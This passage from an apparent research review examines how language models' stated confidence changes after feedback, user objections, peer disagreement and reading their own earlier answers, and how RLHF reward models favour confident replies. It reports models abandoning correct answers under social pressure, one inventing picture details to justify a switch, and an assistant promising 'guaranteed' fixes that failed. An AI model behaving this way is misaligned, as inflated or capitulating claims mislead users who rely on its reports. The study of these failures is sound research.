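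These averages show how confidence changes after a mixed record rather than after repeated failure, because only 32 of the 512 sequences began with four unsolvable tasks. The models received no feedback on contracts they declined, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning so that the models would give their estimates before doing any work. Because every task was new, a failure gave the model evidence about its general ability but not about which approach to try next.

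A fall in confidence is most useful when it is larger for wrong answers than for right ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) did not find a larger fall for wrong answers. It tested whether six open models from the Gemma and Llama families could remember which words they had made up. Each model first copied the second word of some pairs and invented the second word of others. Later in the same conversation, it judged whether each second word had been given or invented, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the runs, the next message told it whether its last judgement was right.

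Feedback lowered confidence. For shorter lists and for words the model had been given, it cut the odds of a higher rating by 14%, and the drop was steeper for longer lists and for invented words. Accuracy barely changed, averaging 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it across the two kinds of word. On average, the models were 0.06 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong in runs without feedback, and 0.06 points less confident when they were right in runs with it. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale, but feedback clearly didn't help the models tell which of their judgements to doubt.

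Some models responded to feedback in unusual ways. On short lists, Llama 3.3 70B got better at telling given words from invented ones, but its confidence became worse than chance at predicting which judgements were right (AUROC 0.34). That figure mostly reflects a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. Among the given words alone, its confidence became more informative. Gemma 3 12B began to confuse the two kinds more often than random guessing would.

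Here too, the feedback reported successes as well as failures, and Ranjan and colleagues compared whole runs with and without it. The drop in confidence therefore reflects the effect of regular feedback of both kinds. Confidence might drop further if a model were told only about its failures.

### One objection to one answer

The programmer with the broken booking page kept objecting to answers about the same problem. Tran looked at a single objection of this kind. Users who object often say that an answer is wrong and also supply a different one, and Tran separated the two.

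Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then varied the user's second message while keeping everything before it the same. In that message, the user asked the model to answer again, agreed with its answer, or objected. Some objections included either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Tran sent each message after both right and wrong answers, so an objection didn't necessarily mean the model was wrong.

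A bare "I think that's wrong" lowered the model's stated confidence by 16 points on average. But confidence also fell by 10 points when the user agreed with the model, and by 10 when the user asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Tran attributes the fall mainly to the conversation getting longer. Length can't explain all of it, though, because the message "Again, briefly" lowered confidence by only 1 point. The objection itself accounts for between 6 and 15 points, depending on which of these messages we compare it with.

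Before the experiment, Tran registered a prediction that the model's stated confidence would rise when the user argued for a wrong answer. Instead, it fell by 17 points. The model was already underconfident in that test before the user's argument, with an average stated confidence of 28% even though 59% of its answers were correct. After the argument, its average confidence was 10% and 44% of its answers were correct.

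This pattern may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In each of Tran's six tests of that model, its stated confidence fell after all four of the main messages, which didn't happen with any other model that gave usable figures. The 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed with them, which is a sensible response. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after all four messages, including those that told it that it was wrong. It also held on to its answers, and its accuracy on the trivia questions went from 70% to 71% after the user argued for wrong answers.

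Phi-4's confidence rose when the user objected, which is the closest any model here comes to the behaviour that users complain about. But its confidence also rose when the user agreed or simply asked again, so we can't attribute the rise to the objection. The extra turn, or having its own first answer in the conversation, could explain it just as well.

### Four measures that disagree

Tran measured stated confidence and three other quantities in the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations. The table gives the average change in each from the first answer to the second. All four measures use a scale from 0 to 1.

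| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Hidden-state probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the model was asked again in the same 200 conversations, its sequence likelihood rose, the confidence it stated as a number fell, and P(True) did not change. Whether the model appears to become more confident therefore depends on which measure a researcher uses.

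Tran's explanation is that each measure responds to something different. Likelihood largely reflects how fluently the model repeats itself, and repeating an answer is easy when it is already in the context. P(True) hardly moves unless the user contradicts the model with a specific wrong answer. In the conversations where the model gave up a right answer after such a contradiction, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. P(True) can't exceed 1, so when the model was asked directly whether its new answer was true, it must have given that answer an average probability of about 0.15 or lower.

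The probe, which Tran trained to recognise right answers at the first turn and then left unchanged, behaved differently again. When the user asked again and the model stayed with a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.38, and by 0.32 on questions kept out of the probe's training. The estimate also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model abandoned a right answer. The probe seems to have followed whichever answer the model had settled on, right or wrong.

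Llama-3-8B showed a smaller version of the same effect, but in four other models the effect did not hold up on new questions. The disagreement between likelihood and P(True) is more general. When Tran compared the two measures on four further models, likelihood rose after a repeated question in three of them, while P(True) again barely changed.

### When other models disagree

A single user's objection is weak evidence, and a model that was right has some reason to ignore it. Several peers who agree on a different answer should be harder to dismiss.

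*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models respond to peers' answers in September 2026. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model answered questions about computer-generated pictures, such as diagrams of gears or stacks of blocks, and gave a short justification and a confidence from 0 to 1. It then saw three replies from unnamed peers and answered again. In one version, the researchers made up three matching replies that contradicted the model. These gave the right answer if the model had been wrong and a plausible wrong answer if it had been right.

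The peers had a large effect on the models' answers but little effect on their confidence. The models abandoned right answers 10 to 61 percentage points more often than when the researchers simply asked for a final answer, and they corrected wrong ones 72 to 95 points more often. Confidence rose for six models and fell for four, never by more than 5 points, and the average change across all ten was almost exactly zero. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up two thirds of its right answers, while its average confidence rose from 92% to 95%.

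In one example, two models that had answered correctly saw the same three wrong replies. One kept its answer, while the other changed its answer and justified the new one by describing three holes that were not in the picture. Both reported a confidence of 0.99 before and after seeing the replies.

Steady confidence may be reasonable here, because the second number often refers to a different answer from the first. A model that has just adopted an answer backed by three peers has some reason to be confident in it. The averages also combine models' reactions to good and bad advice. But a user can't tell from the number that the model has just changed its mind, or that it did so only because others disagreed.

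The largest change in the experiment was an 8-point rise in Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence. It happened when the peers' replies were real answers from other models, which sometimes agreed with Sonnet's own. The figures for Gemini and Meta's Muse Glimmer are less reliable than the rest because many of those models' replies were cut off before the confidence line.

In the *CRAwDAD* debates, one model criticised another's answer. Models that kept their answer remained at least as confident in it as before. Those that switched to their opponent's answer were often more confident in it than they had been in their own. Models were also more likely to switch when their opponent was more confident.

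Some of that rise was justified. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 78% to 87% and the other's from 84% to 89%, so a model that changed its mind had usually switched to the correct answer. The steady confidence of models that held firm is harder to justify. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the confidence of two models that disagreed should have averaged 50%, like that of the policy debaters, but neither model ever started below 60%.

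The experiment tested only two models, each with 32 billion parameters. The opening prompt also told the first speaker to be confident, because in early trials the models tended to doubt their answers and take a long time. The critic might have had more effect with a neutral prompt.

### Repeating a wrong answer without being sure of it

In the ten-attempt experiment by Jiang and colleagues, models often repeated a wrong answer after being corrected, which could suggest that they were very confident in it. The experiment tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, a second model explained the mistake. It had the right answer, and sometimes a full solution, but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The first model then tried again with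 all its earlier answers and all the explanations in its context.

Accuracy climbed for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the level that Jiang and colleagues estimated for a model that used all the feedback. For four of the nine sets, they then had another model sort the errors that the two versions of Claude still made after ten attempts. In 63% to 100% of these cases, depending on the set, Claude had received clear, accurate explanations but failed to use them.

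The problem is easy to see in multiple-choice questions. A model could reach the right answer just by never repeating a rejected option, but the models often kept choosing one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether overconfidence explained why models resisted correction. They used five-digit multiplication, where wording matters little, and measured confidence by the sequence likelihood of each first answer. In the two Llama 4 models they report on in detail, this initial confidence predicted neither final accuracy nor how much the model improved. How their confidence changed over the next nine attempts is unknown.

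Tran's results suggest that a model can repeat a wrong answer many times without much confidence in it, because it has no better one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions wrong. It was still wrong on all of them when the user asked again, and had corrected only three by the tenth turn. When the user gave it the option to abstain, it declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of the questions it had been getting right. The difference between the two rates corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, so the model's abstentions partly distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones.

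These models lacked the right answer, and an objection alone doesn't provide it. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model corrected 12 of its 81 errors and abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers. When the objection included the right answer, the model corrected 65 errors. For errors that had persisted when the question was repeated once, starting a fresh chat corrected none, while supplying the answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on how the user phrased it.

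Tran repeated this test on larger samples and other models, and registered a prediction that no message without an answer would repair as many as 15% of such errors. None did under the planned scoring, although one message came close enough on two models to leave some doubt. Supplying the answer repaired about nine in ten errors for Llama-3-8B and for a larger Qwen model. For Mistral-7B it appeared to repair 72%, but a closer reading showed that some of those responses mentioned the right answer only to reject it, and the true figure was nearer 55%.

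Evidence from documents worked the same way. Quoting a sentence that contained the right answer in the user's message corrected 67% to 76% of these errors. Quoting sentences on the topic that lacked the answer corrected only 2% to 12%, and in one model it also made 70% of the previously right answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues also found that more detailed feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% of the competition problems when it was given explanations, compared with 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

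These findings all concern short questions with one right answer, where a mistake may be harder to recover from than a software bug. A programmer who says the dates are still wrong hasn't explained how to fix them either, but a coding agent can run the program to look for a solution. The studies compare as follows.

| Study | What the model was told | Measure | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
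| Barkan and colleagues | Result of each contract it accepted, with a new task each time | Stated chance of success on the next task | GPT-4.1 flat; Claude Sonnet 3.5 somewhat down |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Right or wrong after each judgement, with a new item each time | Stated confidence, 1 to 6 | Down, for right and wrong judgements alike |
| Tran, Qwen2.5-7B | "I think that's wrong" | Stated confidence | Down 16 points |
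| Tran, Qwen2.5-7B | An objection with a wrong answer | Likelihood, probe and P(True) | Likelihood and probe nearly flat; P(True) down |
| Tran, Phi-4 | An objection with a right or wrong answer | Stated confidence | Up, as it was after agreement |
| Jawaid and colleagues | Three identical contrary answers | Stated confidence | Nearly flat, from −5 to +5 points |
| *CRAwDAD* | Criticism from another model | Stated confidence | Not down if it kept its answer; often up if it switched |
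| Jiang and colleagues | An explanation of each error, for up to ten attempts | Likelihood of the first answer only | Not measured |

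## Does a model become surer by reading its own earlier answers?

A model tends to become more confident in an answer when it can see that it has already given that answer. In the experiment that shows this best, confidence rose by 21 percentage points. That experiment measured confidence in one unchanged answer that nothing had shown to be wrong. But an assistant that keeps failing usually proposes something new each time, and there is much less evidence that its earlier replies make it surer of the next attempt.

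A model's earlier answers might make it surer because it predicts each reply from its whole context. The booking page assistant's context came to include its own "should probably fix it" and "will fix the problem". Such sentences could raise confidence in several ways, and each leads to different predictions.

### How earlier replies could raise confidence

The simplest explanation is imitation. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, a model tends to continue in the same format and style. Its own earlier replies can also act as examples, so two firm announcements of a fix make a third more likely. If this is what happens, rewriting the earlier replies in a more hesitant tone should make the next one more hesitant, even if the fixes stay the same. But imitation explains steady confidence better than rising confidence. For confidence to rise, the model would have to continue a trend,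 such as following "probably" and "will" with "definitely".

Text that has already appeared in the context becomes more probable, so an answer a model gives twice tends to have a higher sequence likelihood the second time, as it did in Tran's conversations. This should only affect answers the model repeats, and it should hardly matter who wrote them first. The booking page assistant named a new cause each time, so repetition can't have made it surer about the date picker.

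A model might also become committed to an answer by giving it, much as people justify their past decisions. If so, it should be more confident in its own answer than in the same answer from somebody else, and slower to give it up. Commitment to one fix wouldn't obviously carry over to another, unless the model was committed to something broader, such as the view that the fault lies in the code.

Finally, a model may become more confident as a conversation gets longer, regardless of what its earlier replies contain. If so, extra turns should raise confidence even if they contain nothing useful.

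| Explanation | What should raise confidence | Does it matter who wrote the earlier text? | Does it apply to a new attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Earlier replies that sound sure | Somewhat, if a model mainly copies its own role | Yes |
| Repetition | The same answer appearing earlier | Hardly | No |
| Commitment | Having given the answer itself | Yes | Only if the model is defending more than one answer |
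| Length | Any extra turns | No | Yes |

### Adding turns that contain nothing useful

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested the effect of conversation length with two guessing games. In one, a model had to name a city from answered questions such as "What continent is the city in?" In the other, based on Twenty Questions, it had to name a thing from yes-or-no answers. The model guessed at each turn, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. They then replaced the newest clue with an uninformative one and measured again. They used clues such as that the city had roads or that people lived there, and, in the other game, questions such as "Is it what it is?"

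The researchers tested a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They asked each model for its confidence both directly and after some step-by-step reasoning. Across 16 comparisons, an empty clue raised stated confidence in seven and lowered it in nine. The largest change was a fall of 5.3 points, and the average was a fall of 0.7.

P(True) was more susceptible to empty clues, at least in the city game, where an empty clue raised it by 5.6 points on average. A useful clue raised it by 14.1, so the empty clue had 40% of the effect of a real one. The effect of the empty clue varied widely between models. P(True) rose by 12 points for the small Llama model and 15 for the large Qwen model, barely moved for the large Llama model, and fell by 4 points for the small Qwen model. In the other game, an empty clue lowered P(True) by 3.9 points on average.

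Zhang, Yang and colleagues also introduced P(Sufficient), the probability the model puts on "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to establish that its guess is correct. Suppose the clues are that a city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the model guesses Bogor, in Indonesia. The guess may well be right, but many other cities fit the clues, so P(Sufficient) should be low and rise only as further clues rule out the alternatives.

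The table gives the average change in each measure, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Measure | City game, empty clue | City game, useful clue | Twenty Questions, empty clue | Twenty Questions, useful clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked directly | −0.1 | +2.4 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Stated confidence, after reasoning | −0.2 | +5.7 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| P(True) | +5.6 | +14.1 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
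| P(Sufficient) | −10.7 | +3.6 | −3.9 | +12.5 |

P(Sufficient) fell after an empty clue in seven of eight comparisons and rose after a useful one in seven of eight. Zhang, Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that P(Sufficient) tracks evidence rather than the number of turns. It separates useful clues from empty ones better than the other measures. Strictly speaking, though, the falls are errors too, because an empty clue, such as that a city has roads, can't make the earlier clues less sufficient.

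So one empty turn barely changed stated confidence on average, though several might change it more. The format of a conversation can also matter in other ways. When the researchers condensed all the clues in the city game into a short summary, the small Llama model's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73% and the large one's rose from 81% to 88%, though accuracy hardly changed. The experiment didn't test whether models become surer by reading their own answers, because the earlier turns contained questions and clues but none of the model's guesses.

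Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, kept the model's own answers in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 15 questions and then responded to four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Over the five turns, Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 points, while GPT's and Gemini's rose by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance. Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise.

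The models were almost 100% confident in their first answers to the factual questions, so their confidence had little room to rise. Nearly all the change came from five open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT's rose by 2.6. Harshavardhan suggests that Claude may have learned to hedge more as it elaborates. One of the possible follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could prompt it to express doubt.

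The paper also reports that calibration got worse when models built on their own answers, but these figures are hard to trust. Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.33 to almost zero when the same questions were repeated in a new chat. The model had no access to the earlier chat, so the improvement must come from the scoring or from chance.

### Copying mistakes

There is better evidence that models imitate their earlier replies in other respects. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and chatbots and had four models write later replies, with and without the full text of the earlier ones. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of analysing data, then asked for a different method. The model wrote the new code correctly when the old code was left out, but when it was included, the model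 carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that were just as good, and it made the typical reply about a quarter shorter because the models revisited earlier material less. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to. Models therefore seem to carry over text that appears in the assistant's role even when they didn't write it, as we would expect if they were imitating it.

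In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked whether the model did the next addition correctly. They counted an addition as correct if it was right given the previous total, so a model could be marked correct at turn 100 even if its total had been wrong for most of the conversation.

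The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But the more mistakes the researchers put into the history, the more new ones the models made. The conversations were equally long, so length can't explain this. Larger models handled long histories better, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

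Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the context didn't include their reasoning from earlier turns. Many current models also reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may now be less of a problem than this experiment suggests. Showing only the last few turns helped a model that didn't reason. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed agents and judged that self-conditioning might have played a part in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the type of task. The estimate is rough because it is often unclear which step in a real task was the mistake.

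If a model imitates its earlier replies, it should follow several confident, wrong replies with another confident, wrong reply. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the next reply would be wrong but didn't measure confidence. They also didn't tell the models that their totals were wrong.

An older experiment came closer to testing both. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), a model that was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" became more overconfident with each round, while its accuracy stayed low, at around 45%. The paper compares the wrong answers in the context to worked examples with wrong solutions. But the question itself may also have had an effect. The model often began its reply with "I apologize for the error", although the user hadn't said there was one, and it may then have given a different answer to match the apology. In Tran's conversations,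 by contrast, repeating a question lowered Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence.

### Seeing its own answer

The strongest evidence for commitment comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible to the model or replaced with "xx". Replacing it in effect erases the model's memory of having answered, which researchers can't do with people.

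The second prompt also included advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose what the advice said.

Overall, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 21 points. The effect was clearest when the advice was blank, because the second prompt then contained no new evidence. In that case, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high and it never changed its answer.

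Disagreement pushed confidence too far the other way. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

which is a drop of 17 points. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average by 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. It gave advice that agreed with it close to the right weight, 1.1 times what Bayes' rule recommends.

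The two errors partly cancel out. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma was 30 points underconfident in its first answer if that answer was hidden, but 9 points overconfident if it was visible. It abandoned 85% of the hidden answers and 39% of the visible ones. This may be why the same model can seem stubborn in one conversation and too easily swayed in another. It would also fit the earlier experiments, where confidence rose most clearly when nobody told the model it was wrong.

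Gemma seems to stick to a visible answer because the answer is its own, rather than because it can copy it. Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying by giving Gemma an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replacing its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was evidently still using the question. They then returned to the city questions and told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, so showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it, even though the answer was just as easy to copy as before.

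Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also rated code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it, mainly when the code was wrong. In that study, however, telling a model who had written the code made little difference. The two results may be compatible if a model favours text only when it appears in its own turn, and a label naming somebody else is enough to stop this.

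Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a single letter, "a" or "b", which is closer to sequence likelihood than to stated confidence. Sequence likelihood and stated confidence can move in opposite directions, so Gemma might not have given a higher number if asked. Gemma also had only one earlier answer to stick to, whereas an assistant that has dropped its first two fixes has no obvious reason to favor them, and the programmer's complaints should count as strong advice against them.

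### Confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence partly reflects commitment, it should predict what a model does with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that there would be a second stage. It was then shown its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or abstain with "I don't know".

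Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice. For the probability of the answer token, the average difference was close to zero. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in the four models that reasoned before answering as in the other four.

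A gap like this doesn't prove much by itself. If a model committed to an answer whenever its confidence was above 70%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

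The result has a simpler explanation, though. A person who mistakenly believes an answer is right will report high confidence and also stand by the answer. The part of their confidence that comes from the mistake predicts whether they will stand by the answer, but not whether it is right, even though they sincerely tried to judge that. Models may be doing the same, in which case their stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness rather than a measure of something else.

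Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states to predict whether it would commit to its answer or abstain. Their AUROC was 0.68 just before the model answered and 0.94 just after, before it was told that it would have to choose. Probes at the later point predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Most of the information about whether the model would stand by its answer therefore appeared once it had answered. This is consistent with commitment, but the same pattern would appear with any judgement about an answer, because the model has to produce an answer before it can judge it.

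To test whether this internal state affected the choice, Kumaran used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. The pattern was the average difference in activations between answers that Gemma had given high and low stated confidence, minus whatever it shared with the equivalent pattern for token probability. Gemma abstained more often than usual when steered towards low confidence as it made its choice. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. These results show that activity linked to stated confidence helps determine whether Gemma answers or abstains.

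The assistant fixing the booking page couldn't abstain, so it was going to suggest a third fix however poor its chances were. That could have kept its confidence high, if stated confidence reflects readiness to give an answer. But Kumaran's models answered each question only once, so we don't know whether or how several failures would change that readiness.

### The same failures under another name

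The empty-clue results suggest that length explains little of any rise in stated confidence. An authorship effect could explain much more, but mostly where a model keeps the same position and nobody tells it that it is wrong. In the policy debates, for example, each debater defended one side throughout, and confidence usually rose by about 10 points, less than the 21 points that Gemma gained from seeing its own answer. However, the two figures come from different measures, and the debate instructions also encouraged confidence.

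Authorship is a poor explanation for the booking page example, because the assistant had been told about every failure and proposed a different fix each time. Imitation fits better, since a model can repeat the confident tone of one fix when it proposes an unrelated one. But none of these experiments tested this by changing the tone of a model's earlier replies and measuring its confidence in a new attempt.

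They also lack a more basic control, in which a model sees the same failed attempts presented as somebody else's. Kumaran and colleagues came close when they relabelled Gemma's answer, but that was a single answer that hadn't failed. A fuller version would start with real conversations in which a model had failed three times and been told about each failure. One version would keep the three attempts in the model's own turns, another would have the user paste them in as a different assistant's work, and a third would keep them in the model's turns but make them sound hesitant. The researchers would then show the model the same fourth fix in every version and ask how likely it was to work. If the model wrote its own fourth fix, its confidence might differ between versions only because the fixes did.

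If commitment matters, the model should be more confident when the failed attempts are its own than when they are another assistant's. If imitation matters, it should be less confident when the earlier attempts sound hesitant. If only length matters, its confidence should be about the same in all three versions, provided they are equally long.

Each version rules out the same three fixes, so the evidence about the bug is identical. But a model's own failures are also evidence about its ability, and it learns less about its ability from another assistant's failures. A sensible model should therefore be a little less confident in a fourth fix it proposes if the three failed fixes were its own than if they were another assistant's. If it is more confident instead, extra information about the bug can't explain it.

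## Does training reward models for sounding sure?

Post-training pushes language models towards high confidence, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from single answers. This effect helps explain why an assistant sounds sure of a fix that doesn't work, but we need a further assumption to explain why the booking page assistant went from "probably" to "guaranteed" as its fixes failed.

The usual suspect is RLHF. Developers start from a model that they have already trained on example conversations. They collect pairs of replies to the same message and ask people which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

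chance = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

If people tend to choose replies that sound sure, the reward model will learn to score such replies highly, and the assistant will learn to write them. Researchers have looked for this bias at each step.

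### What raters and reward models prefer

Raters seem to dislike hedging, but they don't seem to favor emphatic certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public sets of preference data for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, and raters favored plain statements over both.

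These differences are small, and the raters may have rejected hedged texts for their content rather than their hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The hedged texts in the preference data may also have been worse on average.

The bias was much stronger in a reward model trained on the same data. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between emphatic and hedged openings implies that people would prefer the emphatic one 94% of the time, although the raters had favoured emphatic text only slightly. But the openings didn't name a city, so they were unlike the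 replies the reward model was trained on.

This reward model would have scored the booking page assistant lower for saying "definitely" and "guaranteed", since it scored plain statements well above emphatic ones. But a model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges. When 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answers, they chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

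Reward models react differently when confidence is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse replies from a test set and compared two copies of each reply, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the reply was the worse of its pair. Every reward model they tested had this bias to some degree, though it was weaker when the prompt hadn't asked for a confidence score.

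For the better replies, this preference is reasonable, because a good answer deserves high confidence. For the worse ones it is backwards.

### Confidence before and after training

If reward models favour confidence, assistants should become more confident during RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2 without RLHF hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while versions with RLHF did the reverse. Leng and colleagues found a similar change in stated confidence when they compared two models with their later versions, one trained with RLHF and the other with DPO. On commonsense questions, the earlier versions used much of the 0-to-10 scale, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top.

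But calibration sometimes improved. When Leng and colleagues ran RLHF on a version of Llama 3 8B, its ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six tasks, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). In all nine, the model had also become more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence rises a little. For Mistral-7B, most changes were smaller than 2 points in either direction.

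On school mathematics problems answered without reasoning, Llama's accuracy went from 12% to 11% after RLHF, and its ECE rose from 0.86 to 0.88. When nearly every answer is overconfident, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it was about 98% before RLHF and 99% after. Average confidence on this task was already so high that RLHF could hardly raise it.

The best evidence that the reward model matters comes from an experiment by Leng and colleagues, who retrained theirs to prefer high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones, then repeated RLHF with the same prompts. When Llama answered without reasoning, its ECE was lower on all six tasks than after RLHF with the original reward model, averaging 0.37 instead of 0.46. Most of the miscalibration remained, so the reward model's bias is probably not the only cause.

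The best-known comparison is older and uses another measure, the probability a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts these probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, they closely matched how often the model was right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint these charts and explain why the first one looks so good. In the first stage of training, a model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a word comes next 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, while one that gives it 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

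Reinforcement learning does not push a model's probabilities to match how often each answer is right. If option B is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and only right answers earn a reward, the best policy is to choose B every time, and the probability of B climbs towards 100%. So these probabilities can become overconfident even if no rater prefers confident answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three related versions of Mistral-7B, and its results fit this account. The original and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained to predict text, were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with DPO.

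After RLHF, models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated sampling. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five RLHF-trained assistants, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They compared the probability each model stated for an answer with how often it gave that answer when asked the same question ten times. The stated probability had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 comparisons. For GPT-4 on trivia, the ECE was 0.024 for stated probabilities and 0.078 for sampled ones.

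This surprised people at the time, because it meant that an RLHF model's stated confidence could be more trustworthy than its probabilities. It is consistent with what Leng and colleagues found, because Tian and colleagues compared two measures after RLHF, and the better one can still be inflated. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35. Asking for four possible answers, each with its own probability, cut the ECE to 0.20, so some of the overconfidence came from how the researchers asked.

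### Marks for guessing

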